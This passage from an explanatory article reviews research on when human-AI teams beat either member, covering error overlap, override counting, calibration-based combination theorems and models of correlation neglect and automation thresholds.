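A little algebra shows what the weaker member adds. The pair's r² exceeds the stronger member's own squared strength by (weaker − ρ × stronger)² / (1 − ρ²). The weaker member therefore adds nothing if its strength is exactly ρ times the stronger one's. When the correlation is 0.3, that happens to a person with 30% of the network's strength, but when it is 0.7, it happens to a person with 70%. (Below that point the formula has the weaker member helping again, because an ideal combiner could use its answers to cancel out the noise they share. A real team is unlikely to manage this.)

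Steyvers and colleagues count a human-machine pair as complementary only if it beats both a pair of humans and a pair of machines. This test is stricter than the usual one, which requires the pair to beat each of its members working alone. In their model, two humans or two machines do at least as well as one, so a human-machine pair that passes the stricter test also passes the usual one. The stricter test is useful to a developer who could buy a second AI instead of hiring a person.

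The zone of complementarity is based on correlations of 0.33 between human and machine, 0.62 between two humans and 0.71 between two machines. By the formula, a human weaker than the machine needs at least 72% of its strength for the pair to match two machines. A machine weaker than the human needs at least 79% of the human's strength for the pair to match two humans. With no correlation between human and machine, these thresholds would fall to about 41% and 48%. Lower correlation therefore widens the range of partners worth combining, but the weaker partner still needs a minimum strength.

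Steyvers and colleagues used 1,200 photographs at four levels of distortion. They collected 28,997 classifications from 145 people and ran five networks on the same images, each retrained to four different degrees on distorted images. The estimated correlation was around 0.4 between a person and a network, around 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. On some images, at least four of the five networks were wrong although all six people who saw them were right and highly confident. On others, at least five of the six people were wrong but at most one network was.

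Confidence made a large difference to the accuracy of the human-machine pairs, especially on the hardest images:

| What the combination used | Least distorted images | Most distorted images |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 89.5% | 63.6% |
| Labels and human confidence | 90.3% | 68.6% |
| Labels and machine confidence | 92.5% | 70.7% |
| Labels and both kinds of confidence | 92.7% | 72.2% |
| All of these, corrected for each member's habits with particular labels | 93.3% | 74.8% |

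Pairs of one human and one network generally did well against pairs of two humans or two networks. The exceptions included AlexNet, a network with low accuracy, which was sometimes a worse addition to a human than a second human was. The networks are old, so the specific correlations are a poor guide to current systems. The people also never saw the networks' answers, which a formula combined with their own. The results are therefore better evidence of what a well-designed combination could achieve than of what a person who receives advice will do.

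### When each member is better at different kinds of case

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, approach the same limit by asking where each member is strong. They divide the cases into types, which they call regimes. For each type, the human alone has an average loss h and the algorithm alone has an average loss a. They assume that the team's loss on each type lies somewhere between the two. This is the same as giving the human a weight w between 0 and 1, which may differ from type to type:

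team's loss = (1 − w) × a + w × h

Two impossibility results follow quickly:

- If each member's loss is the same on every type, the team can't beat the better member. Its loss on every type is at least the better member's loss, so its average is too.
- If one member is never worse than the other on any type, the team can't beat that member, for the same reason.

Both proofs depend on the assumption that the team's loss lies between its members' losses. Whether this is reasonable depends on how finely we divide the cases. If we treat all 1,000 decisions in Table A as one type, the AI errs on 15% and the human on 20%, so the assumption implies that no team can get more than 850 right. But the ceiling in Table A is 950. The conflict disappears if we treat each of the table's four cells as a separate type. Each member's loss is then either 0 or 1, and the assumption prevents the team from being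 right only when both members are wrong.

To apply these results, a developer therefore has to divide cases finely enough to capture any clue that could help the team tell who is right. Suppose a doctor and an AI each miss 10% of the tumours in blurry scans, but miss different ones. A developer who treated all blurry scans as one type of case would rule out a gain that might be possible.

The assumption is also doubtful for numerical judgements. Donahue and colleagues illustrate their model with doctors who grade a disease from 0 to 5. If the doctor's grade is one too high and the algorithm's is one too low, their average is right, so a team that averages them has a lower loss than either. Donahue and colleagues make the assumption because complementarity would be trivial if the team's loss could take any value. But one of their results is that a person who always gives the algorithm the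 same weight can never produce complementarity, which is often false for numerical estimates.

Where the assumption does hold, the team beats the algorithm exactly when the average of w × (h − a) across cases is negative. In other words, the team must lean on the human mostly where the human is better, and by enough to make up for the cases where it leans on the human wrongly. Donahue and colleagues give four examples with two equally common types of patient. In every example the doctor's average loss is 0.75 and the algorithm's is 0.50:

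| Doctor's loss (type 1, type 2) | Algorithm's loss | Weight on the doctor | Team's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.79 |
| 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.53 |
| 1.15, 0.35 | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 1.48, 0.02 | 0.53, 0.47 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.45 |

In the top row, the team relies on the doctor where she is worse, and does worse than either member. Better weights reduce the loss to 0.53, which is still higher than the algorithm's. With the same weights, the team beats the algorithm when the members' strengths differ more, as in the third row. In the bottom row, both members find type 1 harder, perhaps because those images are blurry, but the team still achieves complementarity because the doctor is so much better on type 2. So a team can be useful even when some cases are hard for everybody.

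Under these assumptions, a complementary team can't improve on the unaided human for every type of case. If it did, the algorithm would have to be better than the human on every type, and complementarity would then be impossible. In the third row, the loss for type 2 patients rises from 0.35 with the doctor alone to 0.46 with the team. If the types correlate with race or income, a developer may not be willing to accept a higher loss for some patients to get a better average.

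### An experiment with evenly matched partners

Bansal and colleagues tested whether people could achieve complementarity when there was plenty of room for it. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers for three tasks: classifying beer reviews as positive or negative, classifying Amazon book reviews the same way, and answering logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. After screening, about 100 people completed each version of each task.

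The researchers chose the questions so that human and AI would be about equally accurate. In pilot studies, unaided people got 87% of the beer reviews and 85% of the book reviews right, so the researchers picked 50 unambiguous reviews of each kind on which the AI scored 84%. On 20 LSAT questions, the AI scored 65% and people in the pilot scored 67%. Participants earned money for each correct answer and, on the reviews, a bonus for exceeding 90%, which they couldn't get by copying the AI. After every review, they learned whether they had been right.

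Some participants worked alone. Others saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, either without an explanation or with one of several kinds:

- reasons for the AI's answer only, which for reviews meant highlighting the words that most influenced it
- reasons for the AI's top two answers
- "adaptive" explanations, which gave reasons for the top two answers when the AI was unsure and for one answer otherwise
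- explanations written by a person instead of generated from the AI (the LSAT task used only these)

Every version of the team outperformed both the AI alone and unaided people on every task. On the beer reviews, people who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence averaged 89% accuracy, against 84% for the AI and 82% for unaided people. Out of 50 answers, they got two or three more right than the AI did. The same kind of assistance raised accuracy over that of unaided people by 20.1% in relative terms on the LSAT questions, but by only 2.2% on the book reviews.

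Bansal and colleagues attribute the small gain on book reviews to overlapping errors. The AI's mistakes correlated much more strongly with people's on that task, so it correctly judged fewer of the reviews that people struggled with. Participants seem to have noticed this. In a sample of their written comments, 30% of those judging book reviews said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% for beer reviews and 11% for the LSAT. These results fit the theory, but they come from comparing only three tasks that also differ in other ways, and the researchers didn't vary the overlap themselves.

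The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task compared with showing only the AI's confidence. On the beer reviews, people who saw reasons for the AI's answer averaged 88%, against 89% for those who saw only its confidence. Explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and the LSAT it made them less accurate when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, it improved accuracy on the AI's mistakes by 5%, perhaps because most of those mistakes were obvious to people. Human-written explanations did no better, although on the beer reviews 70% of participants found the AI useful with adaptive human-written explanations, against 57% when it showed only its confidence.

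This is good evidence that a team can beat both of its members when they are evenly matched and make different errors. It is much weaker evidence about how often that happens outside the laboratory, because the researchers selected the questions to make it likely.

### How much do people and current language models overlap?

Three studies from 2026 report enough data to calculate the ceiling for people and language models. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) compared the majority answer of several crowd workers with the answer of GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, on 952 questions covering science, fact-checking, long documents and detecting deception. Both were right on 390 questions, only the AI on 266, only the people on 85, and neither on 211.

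Shi and colleagues compared committees of three raters with Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini on 3,957 questions related to overseeing AI systems, such as spotting unsafe plans or lies. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compared the majority view of 48 experts with a pair of fine-tuned language models on 89 research pitches in management. The experts and the AI both judged 24 pitches correctly, only the AI was right on 32, only the experts were right on 13, and neither was right on 20.

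| | Human alone | AI alone | Ceiling | Ceiling if errors were independent | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 49.9% | 68.9% | 77.8% | 84.4% | 0.28 |
| Shi and colleagues (Sonnet) | 62.5% | 65.3% | 78.0% | 87.0% | 0.39 |
| Research pitches | 41.6% | 62.9% | 77.5% | 78.3% | 0.03 |

The last two columns follow from the published counts and percentages. In all three studies, the human could in principle add about 9 to 15 points, even where the human was much less accurate than the AI. If the errors had been independent, the maximum gain would still have been nearly 7 points higher in Xu and colleagues' study and 9 points higher in Shi and colleagues' study. The experts' errors on the research pitches were almost independent of the AI's, but 89 pitches are too few to estimate the correlation precisely.

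These ceilings probably overstate how much a human could add on ordinary tasks. Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which both people and models make mistakes, and dropped several on which a model scored around 96%. Xu and colleagues left out a set of factual questions because GPT-5-mini got 98.3% of them right. A human could have added at most 1.7 points on those questions. However, most of the people in the two larger studies were not experts in the subjects they judged, and a specialist might correct more of a model's errors.

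Adding a second AI is usually cheaper than adding a human. On the questions that Shi and colleagues held out for testing, the errors of Sonnet and Gemini had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 for a human and a model. The ceiling on accuracy was 74.9% for the two models together and 78.1% to 79.1% for a model and the human committee. The human committee's advantage over a second model was three or four points of potential accuracy, before counting the cost of three people's time. That advantage may grow as models improve, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more similar errors. However, better models also make fewer errors for a person to correct.

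Other work suggests why the errors of people and models overlap. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that changing one word in an everyday problem can cause both to make mistakes. For example, both do well on a problem in which soup gets warmer, but worse when the soup is on the table and the answer is "colder". *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) found that language models and people make different kinds of error in similar proportions on reasoning tasks. This is weaker evidence of overlap, since two reasoners can make the same kinds of error on different cases.

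It may be hard to reduce the overlap in errors through prompting alone. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that people's and language models' forecasting errors were positively correlated, strongly on one set of forecasting questions and modestly on a set of social-science studies. The researchers prompted the models to predict and correct human errors, to argue against the human's reasoning or their own, and to rely on different information. The correlation stayed positive except when they used the contrarian prompts on the social-science studies.

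Showing people a model's work can make their errors overlap more with the model's. When Shi and colleagues gave raters three candidate answers from Sonnet, the committees' accuracy on the questions Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Their overall accuracy barely changed (62.5% to 61.7%) because they did better on the questions Sonnet got right. The ceiling on team accuracy, calculated as before, fell from 78.0% to about 72%. Shi and colleagues can't show that raters were assigned to the two conditions at random, so some of the difference may come from who took part.

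*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes that each hospital measure the overlap between its clinicians' errors and an AI's on its own cases before deploying the AI. An audit of 100 randomly sampled cases can identify the worst pairings. In such a sample, the human in Table A would correct about 10 of the AI's errors, while the human in Table B would probably correct one or none. Because seeing the AI's answer can change the overlap, the hospital should examine clinicians' decisions both with and without it.

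## Can the team tell who is right when human and AI disagree?

A high ceiling helps only if the team usually sides with whoever is right when the human and AI disagree. In Table A, where the AI alone gets 850 of the 1,000 decisions right and the ceiling is 950, they disagree on 250 cases. The AI is right on 150 of these and the human on 100. If the team tossed a coin each time they disagreed, it would get about 825 decisions right overall, fewer than the AI alone.

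Now suppose the human has some sense of when the AI is wrong. She overrides it in 100 of the 250 disagreements, and she is right in 60 of those and wrong in 40. Each right override turns an error into a correct decision and each wrong override does the reverse, so the team gets 850 + 60 − 40 = 870 right. For any team that departs from the AI only where the human disagrees with it,

gain over the AI = right overrides − wrong overrides

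So the team beats the AI only if more than half of the overrides are right, which is hard when the AI is the better member. In Table A the human is right in only 40% of the disagreements, so an override picked at random probably does harm. For the team to beat the AI, the human has to be more than 1.5 times as likely to override the AI when it is wrong as when it is right.

### Eight ways a decision can turn out

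Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, classify each decision by whether the human's own answer, the AI's answer and the final decision were right. They call the eight combinations "reliance patterns". The last column shows how many of the 1,000 cases fall under each pattern in the example:

| Human's own answer | AI's answer | Final decision | What happened | Cases |
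|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Everybody was right | 700 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | The team rejected a right answer that both gave | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Right override | 60 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance on the AI | 40 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The AI corrected the human | 110 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong override (under-reliance) | 40 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | The team rejected a wrong answer that both gave | 0 |
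| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Everybody was wrong | 50 |

They then define two conditions. Human correction holds if right overrides outnumber wrong ones (60 to 40 here). Algorithmic correction holds if the AI is right more often than wrong when the final decision follows it over the human (110 to 40 here). If the team always accepts an answer that both members give, it achieves complementarity exactly when both conditions hold.

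The first difference, 60 − 40 = 20, is the team's gain over the AI, and the second, 110 − 40 = 70, is its gain over the human. The gain over the human equals the gain over the AI plus the AI's original lead, or 20 + 50. So if the AI is the more accurate member, human correction guarantees algorithmic correction, and the developer only has to check the overrides.

A person can handle each kind of disagreement well and still fail this check. Suppose she keeps her answer in 55 of the 100 cases where only she is right, and accepts the AI's answer in 90 of the 150 where only the AI is right. In both situations she follows whichever of them is right more often than not, which is how Campagner and colleagues define "appropriate reliance". But 55 of her overrides are right and 60 are wrong, so the team gets 845 cases right, five fewer than the AI would alone.

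Real teams also sometimes reject an answer that both members gave, perhaps because a second look changes somebody's mind. On yes-or-no questions this helps if both were wrong and hurts if both were right. The general condition for beating the AI is therefore

right overrides − wrong overrides > shared right answers rejected − shared wrong answers rejected

For the team to beat the human as well, the cases where the AI corrected the human, minus the cases of over-reliance, must also exceed the right-hand side. Campagner and colleagues prove that a team achieves complementarity exactly when both inequalities hold, however it reaches its decisions.

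### How many cases does it take to find out?

To measure the gain over the AI, a developer needs the AI's answer, the final decision and the truth for each case. Cases where the final decision matches the AI's answer drop out of the comparison, because the team and the AI are then both right or both wrong. She only has to count how often the team was right in the remaining cases. (She needs the human's separate answers only for the comparison with the human alone.)

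The example has 100 such cases, with 60 overrides right and 40 wrong. If overrides were no better than coin tosses, the difference between the number right and the number wrong would average zero, with a standard error equal to the square root of the number of overrides, here 10. The observed difference of 20 is two standard errors from zero. This calculation is called McNemar's test. The result is fairly good evidence that the human helps, but it took a thousand decisions to get it.

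The developer would learn little from a smaller trial. With 200 cases and the same rates, they would expect 12 right overrides and 8 wrong ones, a difference of less than one standard error. Even with 1,000 cases, a team that was truly this good would pass the two-standard-error mark only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes roughly 2,000 cases. The developer would need even more if they tested the team on one set of cases and the AI on another, because chance differences between the sets would add noise. With 1,000 cases in each set, the same two-point difference would be only 1.3 standard errors.

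Beating zero may not be enough either. At the prices considered earlier, this team's 20 extra correct decisions wouldn't cover the human's effort if an error loses 1, but they would easily cover it if an error loses 9. (Where some errors are worse than others, the overrides have to be weighted by what each one gains or loses.)

### Seven clinical datasets

Campagner and colleagues applied their conditions to seven datasets in which clinicians made a diagnosis alone, saw an AI's answer, and then made a final decision. An override here means the clinician kept their initial diagnosis when the AI disagreed.

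| Task | AI system | Human alone | AI alone | Team | Right overrides | Wrong overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee lesions on MRI | Simulated | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heartbeat patterns on ECGs | Simulated | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Bleeding risk in colonoscopy videos | Simulated | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Inflammation in the small bowel | Simulated | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
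| Activity of ulcerative colitis | Simulated | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Spinal fractures on X-rays | Real | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
| Colorectal lesions on video | Real | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |

The team achieved complementarity in the last three datasets. In the other four, the AI was the more accurate member and human correction failed. The gap in the small-bowel data (336 against 350) is so small that chance could easily explain it, but the gap for bleeding risk is much too large to be due to chance.

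The X-ray data show why the general condition is needed. The 45 right and 9 wrong overrides gained a net 36 correct decisions. But the orthopaedists also rejected 26 answers that they and the AI had both given, and 16 of those were right, for a net loss of 6. Overall, the number of correct decisions rose by 30, from 224 for the AI alone to 254 out of 288. In the colitis data, rejecting shared answers helped, accounting for 37 of the 70 correct decisions that the team gained over the clinicians alone.

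None of the seven teams beat an AI that was more accurate than the clinicians. The four teams that failed did so mainly because clinicians rejected too much good advice. Campagner and colleagues instead suggest a "dominance trap", in which people who work with a strong AI come to rely on it too much and stop correcting it. But by their own counts, clinicians on these four teams who were right when the AI was wrong kept their answer between 85% and 91% of the time, so they were correcting most of the errors they could. Clinicians who were wrong when the AI was right also kept their answer between 59% and 84% of the time, compared with only 19% and 23% in the two studies with real AI systems.

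This kind of stubbornness causes many errors because the AI is right more often than the clinician. In the bleeding data, only the AI was right in 1,025 cases and only the clinician was right in 485. A clinician who stuck to their first diagnosis equally often in both groups would make about two wrong overrides for each right one.

These data have several limitations. All four failures involved simulated AI systems, whose errors may overlap with clinicians' errors differently than a real product's would, so the results can't separate the effect of a stronger AI from the effect of a simulated one. Each clinician also judged many cases, which makes the totals less informative than they look. In three datasets, the totals don't match the study descriptions. For example, seven orthopaedists reading 12 X-rays each would produce 84 decisions, not 288.

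### Broken legs

A person is right to override an AI when they know a decisive fact that it lacks. Campagner and colleagues describe this with the term "broken leg", borrowed from the psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* compared clinicians' judgement with simple formulas. Suppose a formula predicts from a professor's age and habits that he will very probably go to the cinema tonight. If you know that he broke his leg this morning, you should ignore the formula.

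Almost any expert will meet some broken legs, but for the team to be complementary, she also has to avoid seeing them where there are none. Suppose that in 20 of the 1,000 decisions the AI is wrong and the human knows a fact that proves it. If she overrides the AI only in those cases, the team gets 870 right. But suppose she also overrides it in 30 other cases that seem special to her, chosen no better than at random. The AI is right in about 87% of the remaining cases, so about 26 of these 30 overrides will be wrong and 4 right. The team then gets about 848 right, slightly fewer than the 850 the AI gets alone, even though the human recognised every real broken leg.

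American bail judges seem to mistake many ordinary cases for exceptions that an algorithm would get wrong. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, studied judges who could overrule a risk-scoring algorithm when deciding whom to release before trial. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most made overrides that were no better than random ones.

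Right and wrong overrides are hard to count in this setting because nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have committed an offence if released. A judge may also override the algorithm because she tolerates more or less risk, not because she has misjudged the defendant. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the study from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that the researchers therefore estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had chosen whom to release while releasing the same share of defendants as each judge did. The misconduct rate under the judges was 2.4 percentage points higher on average.

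The judges overrode 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain. They could see facts that the algorithm did not use, such as details of the current charges and the defendant's mental health, and these could have justified some overrides. The 10% of judges who beat the algorithm seem to have found some cases where overriding it was right. In a survey, they put more weight on facts such as drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the weaker judges seemed to put more weight on demographic factors such as race.

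After hearing a case about somebody arrested for a serious violent felony while on release, the weaker judges also released fewer of the unrelated defendants who came next. Their release rate fell by about 12 percentage points at its lowest. The stronger judges showed no such pattern. The two groups had similar experience, demographics and politics, although the weaker judges were more likely to have worked in law enforcement. A court would therefore have had trouble using CVs to choose judges who would override well, and would have had to look at their past decisions.

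### Why confidence alone can't settle disagreements

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that no fixed rule for combining the human's and the AI's stated confidence is safe, even if both members' reports are perfectly honest and accurate. A team might use such a rule to avoid relying on hunches, for instance by averaging the two statements or following whoever is more confident.

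The theorem covers yes-or-no questions where the goal is to get as many right as possible. It assumes that each member gives a probability of yes and is calibrated, meaning, for example, that the answer is yes in exactly 70% of the cases where that member says 70%. A rule then turns the members' probabilities into a single yes or no. A rule is reliable if it never gets fewer cases right than the *less* accurate member, whatever the cases are like. This requires much less than complementarity, but Peng and colleagues show that every reliable rule always follows the same member, except when that member gives a probability of exactly 50% or another member is completely certain.

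An example built in the same way as their proof shows what goes wrong. A team faces 64 cases and averages the two probabilities:

| Cases | Right answer | AI's probability of yes | Human's probability of yes | Average | Who is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | Yes | 90% | 100% | 95% | Nobody |
| 3 | No | 90% | 40% | 65% | AI and team |
| 2 | Yes | 100% | 40% | 70% | Human |
| 27 | No | 0% | 10% | 5% | Nobody |
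| 3 | Yes | 60% | 10% | 35% | Human and team |
| 2 | No | 60% | 0% | 30% | AI |

Both members are calibrated. For example, the AI assigns a 90% probability to yes in 30 cases, and the answer is yes in 27 of them. Each member gets 59 of the 64 cases right, but the team gets only 58. Following the more confident member leads to the same decisions as the team's, so it also gets 58 right.

A member's calibrated probability can stop being calibrated once you know the other member's. When the AI gives 90%, the answer is usually yes, but in the three cases where the human gives 40% at the same time, it is always no. Peng and colleagues use this in their general proof. If a rule sometimes contradicts a given member, they take a pair of probabilities where it does and construct a set of cases in which the rule is wrong for that pair and the member does better overall than the rule. They do this for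 every member and merge the sets, and the rule does worse than every member on the merged set.

Certainty is the exception because when a calibrated member says 100%, the answer is yes, whatever anyone else thinks. Being 95% sure isn't enough for the guarantee. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest giving one member the main responsibility and letting the other override only obvious mistakes, which amounts to allowing overrides just for broken legs. But the judges who saw spurious exceptions may also have felt sure, and the guarantee doesn't hold for a person who is certain and wrong.

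The theorem rules out a guarantee based only on knowing that both members are well calibrated. It is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that averaging usually fails or that complementarity is rare. It also depends on counting right and wrong answers. If we instead score the probabilities by squared error, the average is never worse than the less accurate member.

To do better, the developer needs to know the joint distribution, meaning how often each combination of the human's answer, the AI's answer and the truth occurs. Records of cases like the 64 above would show that the answer is always no when the AI says 90% and the human says 40%, and always yes when the AI says 60% and the human says 10%. Each of the six combinations in the table has a single right answer, so a rule based on the records would get all 64 cases right without the human or the AI learning anything new about them.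 Independent errors would also let the team do better, and they are why a majority vote of many decent jurors works so well, but a developer can't assume that a human and an AI err independently.

### Learning whom to follow

Records of this kind take time to build up. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) analyses how fast a person could learn, case by case, when to follow the AI. It measures "regret", the total utility the learner loses compared with somebody who knew the best policy from the start. For any learning method, there are situations where the expected regret over T cases is at least proportional to √(H × B × T), where H is the number of confidence levels the human has and B is the number the AI has. The bound grows with H × B because the learner may have to find out separately what to do for each combination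 of human and AI confidence. An AI that reports 100 levels of confidence instead of 10 roughly triples this bound.

Learning is easier if the two confidences are "aligned", meaning that the chance that the answer is yes never falls when both members become more confident of yes. (The 64 cases badly violate this condition, because the answer is always yes at 60% and 10% but always no at 90% and 40%.) With perfect alignment, the best policy is to say yes whenever the AI's confidence is above a cut-off that depends on the person's own confidence. She then has only H cut-offs to learn, and the bound on regret no longer depends on the number of AI levels. In data from two experiments with human subjects, a learner that assumed perfect alignment could do better than one that didn't, even though the alignment was imperfect.

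These results assume that the person finds out the right answer after every case, whatever she decided. A doctor who starts antibiotics before the lab results arrive does find out, but a bail judge who detains somebody or a bank that turns down a loan doesn't, so they would learn more slowly.

What if there are hardly any records, because the AI is new or the task is? *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* asks when a decision-maker can be sure of gaining from a second source whose accuracy is uncertain. In its main model, she makes numerical estimates and knows how good the first source is and how the two sources' estimates vary together. She doesn't know exactly how closely the second source tracks the truth. If she did know, almost any new information in it would help. Because she doesn't, she can be sure of a gain only if

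γ < δ × (1 − R²)

Here δ is the weakest link she considers possible between the second source and the truth, γ is the largest covariance she considers possible between the two sources' errors, and R² is the share of the variation in the truth that the first source explains. The paper writes the last factor as an equivalent ratio of variances. If the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, any positive δ is enough. If they are positively correlated, R² has to be low enough for the condition to hold.

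The paper takes the human as the first source and the AI as the second, but the same algebra applies to a developer who knows her AI well and is deciding whether to add a person. The human's shared errors can be up to half of δ if the AI explains half of the variation, but only a tenth of δ if it explains 90%. So as the AI gets better, the developer needs stronger evidence about the human before she can count on any gain.

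The guaranteed gains were small in practice too. On 43 social-science experiments, combining people's forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models in this cautious way reduced the squared error by about 3% compared with the best use of the human forecasts alone, and by about 6% with the one prompt that made the errors negatively correlated. On a larger set of forecasting questions, where errors overlapped heavily, the error barely fell.

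More data won't always solve the problem, either. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) considers a system that decides for each case whether to trust the human or the AI. To choose well, the system has to identify the cases in which each is better. This gets harder as the human's expertise becomes finer-grained, and a perfect choice becomes impossible when she relies on information the system can't observe. If a doctor correctly disagrees with the AI because of something the patient told her, the system's records may look just like those of a patient who told her nothing.

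This is awkward for the developer, because private information is also the best reason to have a human on the team. A system that could predict from its own data exactly when the doctor is right could often make the diagnosis itself. When the doctor's advantage comes from information the system doesn't have, she may be the only one who can tell when to use it. The developer can't check her reasons from the data, but can still count how many of her overrides turn out to be right.

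## Why can AI advice make a team worse than its best member?

A doctor who receives an AI's opinion has more information than before, and free information never hurts an ideal decision-maker. Yet teams often do worse than the AI alone, and sometimes worse than the unaided human. The explanation has to lie in how people use the advice. Amin and colleagues express this as an equation:

human's loss alone − human's loss with advice = marginal value of the advice − penalty for imperfect use

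The marginal value assumes ideal use. The penalty measures how far the person's decisions are from those an ideal user would make with the same information.

We can call the shortfall from ideal use a "penalty" under any measure of loss. The theorem also gives a simple way to calculate it for Bregman losses, a family that includes squared error and the log loss (or cross-entropy) often used to score probability forecasts. We score the person's decision as if the ideal decision were the truth. If the ideal forecast for a patient is 30% and the doctor says 50%, that patient contributes 0.2² = 0.04 to the penalty under squared error. But if the doctor only has to answer yes or no, and all errors are equally bad, believing the chance is 45% instead of 30% adds no penalty because both forecasts lead to "no".

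The equation compares the team with the human alone, but a little algebra gives the comparison that a developer who is free to automate needs:

AI's loss alone − human's loss with advice = marginal value of the human − the same penalty

The team beats the AI only if the human adds more than the team loses by misusing the AI's advice. When the AI already has most of the relevant information, even slightly careless use of its advice can cancel out what the human adds.

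Both equations assume that the person collects the same information with or without advice. If she examines a patient less carefully because the AI has already given an answer, her own judgement gets worse too, and the penalty doesn't include that loss.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Amin and colleagues work out the penalty for correlation neglect, a common mistake in which a person treats advice as independent evidence although it draws partly on facts she has already used.

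Suppose a doctor estimates the level of some substance in a patient's blood from three test results. The AI also uses three results, including two of the doctor's. Both sets of results point to a level 6 units above the average patient's. If the doctor trusts her own results exactly as much as the population average, her estimate without the AI is 3 units above average. If she then treats the AI's 6 as a third, independent source of equal weight, she moves to 4. But this counts the two shared results twice. The AI has only one result that she lacks, and the ideal estimate is about 3.3.

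The general model describes each source by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its errors, so a more precise source makes smaller errors. Let *h* be the precision of the human's information and *a* the precision of the AI's. The prior precision, *p*, is 1 divided by the variance of the quantity itself across cases, and it says how good a guess the population average is. The overlap coefficient, λ, is the share of the AI's information that the human already has. In the blood example it is 2/3. The average squared errors are then:

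- human alone: 1/(p + h)
- AI alone: 1/(p + a)
- human who takes the AI's advice but neglects the overlap: 1/T + 2λa/T², where T = p + h + a

In the third formula, 1/T is the loss she would have if the sources really were independent. The other term is the added loss from the overlap, which arises partly because the advice contains less new information and partly because she counts the old information twice.

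Comparing the formulas gives two thresholds for the AI's precision. The augmentation threshold is the point above which advice helps the human. If the overlap is below one half, any AI helps, however weak. Above one half, the AI helps only if

a > (p + h) × (2λ − 1)

The automation threshold is the point above which the AI alone does better than the advised human:

2λa × (p + a) > h × (p + h + a)

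Complementarity is possible only between the two. Suppose the prior precision and the human's precision are both 1. With an overlap of 0.67, the thresholds are about 0.68 and 1.10, so the team is the best option only if the AI is somewhere between two thirds as precise as the human and a tenth more precise. The formulas give these losses:

| AI's precision | Human alone | AI alone | Human who neglects the overlap | Ideal user of both |
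|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.507 | 0.483 |
| 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| 1.30 | 0.500 | 0.435 | 0.463 | 0.427 |
| 1.49 | 0.500 | 0.401 | 0.450 | 0.401 |

In the top row, the advice has a marginal value of 0.017 but the penalty for misusing it is 0.024, so the human would do better without it. At a precision of 1.30, the advice helps the human a good deal, but the developer should prefer the AI alone because the human's marginal value is only about 0.007, while the penalty is 0.036.

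With an overlap of 0.45, the augmentation threshold disappears and the team is the best option until the AI's precision reaches about 1.55. Above an overlap of 0.75, complementarity never occurs, and the advised human does worse than the unaided human or the AI, whichever is more precise. The general formula for this limit is 1/2 + h/(2(p + h)), so complementarity can occur at higher overlap when the human's information is very precise.

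### Does automation eventually win?

Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is inevitable if AI systems keep improving and people don't get better at using them. As an AI uses more of the available cues, such as those in medical records, it picks up facts the human knows and facts she doesn't in roughly constant proportions. Its precision therefore rises while the overlap stays about the same, and eventually the precision passes the automation threshold.

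This depends on the penalty. An ideal user never does worse than the AI alone, as the last column of the table shows. At a precision of 1.30, she still does slightly better than the AI.

The bottom row is a boundary case. The human and the AI can't have more information in common than the human has, so the overlap can't exceed h/a. With an overlap of 0.67 and a human precision of 1, the AI's precision therefore can't exceed 1.49. At that point the AI already has all the human's information, so the ideal user only ties with it. Her marginal value is zero, and any cost for her time makes automation the better option. The algebra also shows that the automation threshold always comes before this point, so in the model the AI overtakes a person who neglects the overlap while she still has information that it lacks.

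"Inevitable" is too strong even within the model, because the AI may run out of information before it reaches the threshold. Suppose the overlap is 0.45 and the AI's records have a total precision of 1.2. However well the AI reads them, it will stay below the threshold of 1.55, and the advised human will keep outperforming it. In this case, slightly less than half of her information comes from outside the records, perhaps from talking to the patient. With no overlap, there is no automation threshold, because treating the advice as independent is then correct.

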